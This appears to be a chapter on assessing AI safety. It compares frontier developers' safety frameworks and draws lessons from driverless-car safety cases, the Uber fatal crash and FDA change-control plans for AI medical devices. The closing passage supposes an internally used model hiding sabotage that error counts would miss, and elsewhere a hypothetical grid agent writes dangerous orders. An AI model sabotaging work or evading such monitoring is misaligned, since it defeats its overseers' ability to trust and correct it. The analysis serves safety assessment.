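Three organisations have compared developers' safety frameworks or practices systematically. Their December 2025 editions are useful for seeing what is missing.

SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, because much of what SaferAI was looking for was missing from every framework. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on risk or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

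The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or D−.

The updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records which of nine elements appear in each of twelve policies, but does not score them. All twelve include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, and eight describe conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy was one of these eight, but its 2026 rewrite dropped the earlier commitment to pause, so such a comparison can go out of date within months.

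Critics object that these exercises grade documents more than conduct. A company can earn full marks for promising classifiers in its framework while leaving them switched off for some users, as Anthropic did with its contractors. The Future of Life Institute (2025) partly addresses this objection by asking companies what they did and publishing their answers, though these are the companies' own accounts. In its answers, OpenAI named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model, and said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates.

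An audit of conduct would compare a developer's promises with its records. Anthropic commissions such a review from outside about once a year, limited to whether it followed its main procedures. An earlier internal review, which Anthropic summarised in October 2024, found that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the effect on safety minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. A nuclear operator that missed an inspection date could not double the interval on its own authority, though Anthropic's change may have been sensible.

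### What should reopen an analysis

A safety case describes a system at one moment. The European Code has the fullest list of reasons for a developer to look again:

- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially.
- People use it in a materially different way.
- It, or a similar model, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was wrong, for example because better tests now exist.

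If the developer makes the change deliberately, it should update its report before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months.

The last reason to reopen a safety case is that one of its assumptions turns out to be false, which can happen without an accident or a change to the model. For example, the grid company's safety case assumes that its list of local breakers is correct. If an engineer finds a main-line breaker on the list, the company should suspend the agent and reopen the case that day, even if the agent has never operated that breaker.

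Between its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, though a model that does research on its own could do a great deal of work in that time.

Google's test is narrower than the Code's. Google assesses a model before its first outside release and assesses later versions again if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This saves work on trivial updates, but Google decides what counts as material. Some important changes, such as the grid agent's more convincing explanations of its orders, also have little to do with performance.

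Under American aviation rules, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects the aircraft's fitness to fly. Every other change is major and needs the regulator's approval. The manufacturer therefore has to justify skipping the full review, whereas under Google's test a new version gets no full review unless someone finds a material improvement.

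The rule works only if the documentation is updated when the design changes. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX covered new flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the analysis listed 0.6 degrees as the most the software could move the horizontal tail. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but the analysis that the FAA received still had the old figure.

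AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so a full review of every update would be impractical. A company can instead choose in advance which measurements would trigger a full review. Suppose the interlock has blocked an average of ten orders a year since the grid company restricted its agent to local circuits. At that rate, four or more blocked orders in a calendar month would happen by chance only about once in eight years, so the company could make four its trigger.

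If a new model tripled the rate, each month would have about a 24% chance of setting off the trigger, and the company would take about four months on average to notice. Lowering the trigger to three would cut this to about two months, but would also cause a false alarm about every year and a half. Two months is still a long time for an agent that could black out a region, so the company would do better to test each new model before it writes any real orders.

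## How driverless cars and AI medical devices are assessed

Some AI systems already go through hazard analysis, a safety argument and outside approval before the public uses them. Companies that run driverless taxis write safety cases and, in California, need the state's permission to operate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices that contain machine learning before anyone can sell them. Many of these products rely on neural networks, which engineers can't examine part by part, so assessors need another way to judge their safety.

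### Saying where a car may drive

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer intends a driverless car to work, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, attached a statement and map of its domain to a filing with California's utilities commission. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved that domain on 21 November 2025.

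The domain limits what engineers have to analyse. If it excludes snow, they don't have to show that the car can drive in snow, only that it will detect snow and stop somewhere safe. The grid company did something similar when it restricted its agent to local circuits. Its safety case failed because its description of the operating conditions left out the temporary links.

### The standards for cars

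Engineers use several standards together because a car can hit a pedestrian for different reasons.

| Document | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A loose cable disables a camera |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when every part works as designed | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | The training images show few people in wheelchairs |
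| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The argument ignores what the car does after a collision |

Under ISO 26262, a team rates each hazardous fault by how badly it could injure someone (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). A table converts the ratings into a level. The highest, D, calls for the strictest design and testing.

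Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift out of its lane in town. The drift could kill someone (S3) and the car is often in town (E4), but most drivers could steer back (C2), so the fault gets level C. In a car without a driver, nobody can steer back, so the controllability rating rises to C3 and the fault gets level D.

Teams using ISO 21448 look for conditions that can make a car behave dangerously even when nothing has malfunctioned. They address the dangerous situations they know about by redesigning the car or limiting where and when it can drive, and they use road tests and simulation to find others. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to components that learn from data. UL 4600 lists what a safety case must address but sets no numerical limit on risk, so the developer has to justify its own limit.

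According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), avoiding "unreasonable risk" is the central principle of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds the same idea in the UN and EU rules on automated driving, which use human driving as the baseline. The EU rules tie this comparison to the car's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), but the UN regulation doesn't. Without that link, a car could look safer than human drivers only because it drives on easier streets.

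### From Waymo's hazards to a release decision

The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo (2023) divides the hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. A broken sensor would be an architectural hazard. Driving past a parked van too fast to stop for a child would be a behavioural hazard, even if every sensor worked. An operational hazard might be a passenger stepping out into traffic.

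For behavioural hazards, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) organises the acceptance criteria by several features of a conflict, including how severe the harm could be and what role the car plays. The role matters because a car might rarely start a conflict but react badly to other people's mistakes, and a single total for all conflicts could hide this.

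Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Waymo also compares its software's collision avoidance with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road, which is a stricter test than a comparison with the average driver.

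*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the release decision as an assessment of residual risk. Waymo uses twelve criteria in this assessment. In an announcement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the company says that together the criteria help ensure that the software meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place and use, and controls known risks, and that monitoring can catch new ones. According to Victor (2021), a readiness review then leads to a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which gives final approval.

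Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed method for this decision. The Safety Board is part of the company, much like the committees at AI developers, but unlike those developers, Waymo also needs the state's approval.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions it reports, and the 95% confidence intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human crash rate is known exactly.

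| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo takes the human rates from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the last reduction would be about 74%.

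Independent researchers found a smaller but still large reduction in crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. They read the incident reports and counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

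The result depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents in the study's sample, most of them trivial. Counting them all would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that clearly deserved a police report would put it 88% below. Teoh and colleagues included the doubtful cases to be cautious.

Neither analysis establishes whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles at the rate in the institute's study, so Waymo would have had a 33% chance of having none even if its cars were no safer. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

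A low crash rate also doesn't establish that a car is safe enough. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo says its safety case has to justify each release beforehand, and that the crash record then helps check whether the process works. The record combines many versions of the software, so a dangerous new version could drive millions of miles before the overall crash rate noticeably changed.

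Most other companies publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes at all the companies that report driverless crashes in the United States, but without mileage data it can't estimate how often their cars crash.

### What Uber's assessment missed

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

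The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't recognise that she was crossing. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software identified a likely collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had programmed this delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, but that person was looking at a phone. The company also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the test crew from two people to one.

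The assessment failed first at hazard identification. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and a HAZOP team would probably have listed this hazard if it had asked how a pedestrian might deviate from the expected route. Looking for broken parts wouldn't have been enough, because the sensors worked.

Uber's self-driving unit also failed in choosing controls. The delay, the disabled brakes and the smaller crew all made the car more dependent on one person's attention. The unit had no formal safety plan requiring anyone to consider these changes together. Investigators listed its inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor in the death.

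Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. One was Herzberg's death. The other happened in 2023, when a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### How a medical hazard becomes harm

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, tracing how a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation and then to harm. For software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable, the hazard could be a missed alarm. A nurse who trusts the software attends to someone else, the unstable patient goes untreated, and the patient dies.

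The manufacturer can estimate separately how often the hazardous situation arises and how often it leads to harm. If 1 patient in 1,000 goes untreated because of a missed alarm, and 1 in 20 of those patients dies, the risk is 1 death per 20,000 patients. As in Guide 51, a control can reduce either rate. A second alarm would reduce the first, and more frequent rounds by nurses would reduce the second.

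### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer may want to retrain such software as it collects more data. A significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Under a predetermined change control plan, the agency can approve specific future changes when it approves the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says the plan should have three parts:

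- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The guidance gives hypothetical examples of what a plan would allow.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and the software still detects instability about as well | The software can now predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this |
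| Skin-lesion software for doctors | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or patients use it themselves |

The manufacturer must also follow the protocol. For example, if a retrained model misses a performance target in the plan, the FDA would treat releasing it as a deviation, which generally puts the device in breach of federal law. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure.

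In the patient-monitor example, the manufacturer compares every update with the original device. If the original detects 95% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points, every update must detect at least 93%. If the manufacturer compared each update with the previous version instead, five updates could reduce detection to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing with the original prevents the gradual increase in risk that can occur when AI developers judge a new model against their rivals' latest models.

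The grid company could agree on a similar plan with its developer for testing each new model. This would work for small updates, but new versions of frontier models often have abilities that nobody specified, and the patient monitor went outside its plan because it gained an unplanned ability.

### From the whole system to the learned component

Engineers working on driverless cars or AI medical devices can use AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

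The method begins with the hazards of the whole system. In one of its examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. Engineers turn this into a requirement they can test on the model: the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They collect evidence at each stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a component for automatic emergency braking and reports that the method produces 34 evidence documents.

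The grid company could define the scope and requirements for its agent, and test the model before and after installing it. But the developer carries out the data and training stages. It trained the model for many other purposes and probably wouldn't show the company its data. Hawkins and colleagues also designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn a set task from examples with known answers, so the method would need adapting even if the developer cooperated.

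### What a general-purpose model lacks

A driverless taxi and a patient monitor each have a stated use, so engineers know what to test. Both also have a human baseline, such as the local crash rate or how often unaided clinicians spot an unstable patient. People can count the harms, although they may disagree about which to include.

Driverless cars also provide frequent feedback on their safety. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet driving three million miles a week would have about two a week, so a large increase would be noticeable within a month or two. Before it restricted its agent, the grid company expected only 0.3 wide outages a year, so it would need years to notice the same proportional increase.

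A frontier model has these features only for some of its uses. A developer can count the mistakes the model makes in code and compare its error rate with that of human programmers. There is no comparable count for catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, and the assessment is meant to prevent the events that would have to be counted.

The safety evidence for driverless cars has a similar gap. Someone who took control of a whole fleet could cause many deaths in an hour, and millions of miles of safe driving provide almost no evidence about how likely that is. Waymo's developers have to base their argument about such an attack on the design and security of their system, as an AI developer would.

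### Assessing each deployment separately

One way to recover the missing features would be to assess each deployment of a general-purpose model as a separate product. This has some support from Hawkins and colleagues, who hold that safety considerations only make sense within a particular system and setting.

The approach suits the grid agent. The company knows what the agent is for, can compare the agent with the engineers who used to write the orders, and can count outages and blocked orders. A separate assessment could find the database error, the temporary links and the overworked operator, which the model's developer would probably miss.

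But some severe risks come from many deployments failing together. Suppose 40 grid companies use the same model, and each estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that an unusual input will make its agent black out its region. If the failures are independent, there is almost no chance that ten regions will fail in the same year. If they all come from one flaw in the model and the same input reaches every agent, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 40 regions will lose power together. Each company, assessing only its own deployment, would estimate the same risk in both cases.

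Assessing each deployment separately would also do little about weapons, because someone who wants to make a pathogen with a model won't submit a safety case. They would most likely use a general-purpose chatbot, which counts as one deployment but has no narrow use, so assessing it raises the original problem again. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open model can also create a deployment that no assessor sees. Separate assessments could miss manipulation too, if many products each had a small effect on the same voters.

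A developer uses a model internally before any customer does. It could treat this internal use as a deployment too, by stating a purpose, such as writing code, and keeping detailed records of what the model does. It could then count the model's coding errors and compare them with its engineers' errors. But if the model were hiding sabotage, the count would not include the most important incidents.
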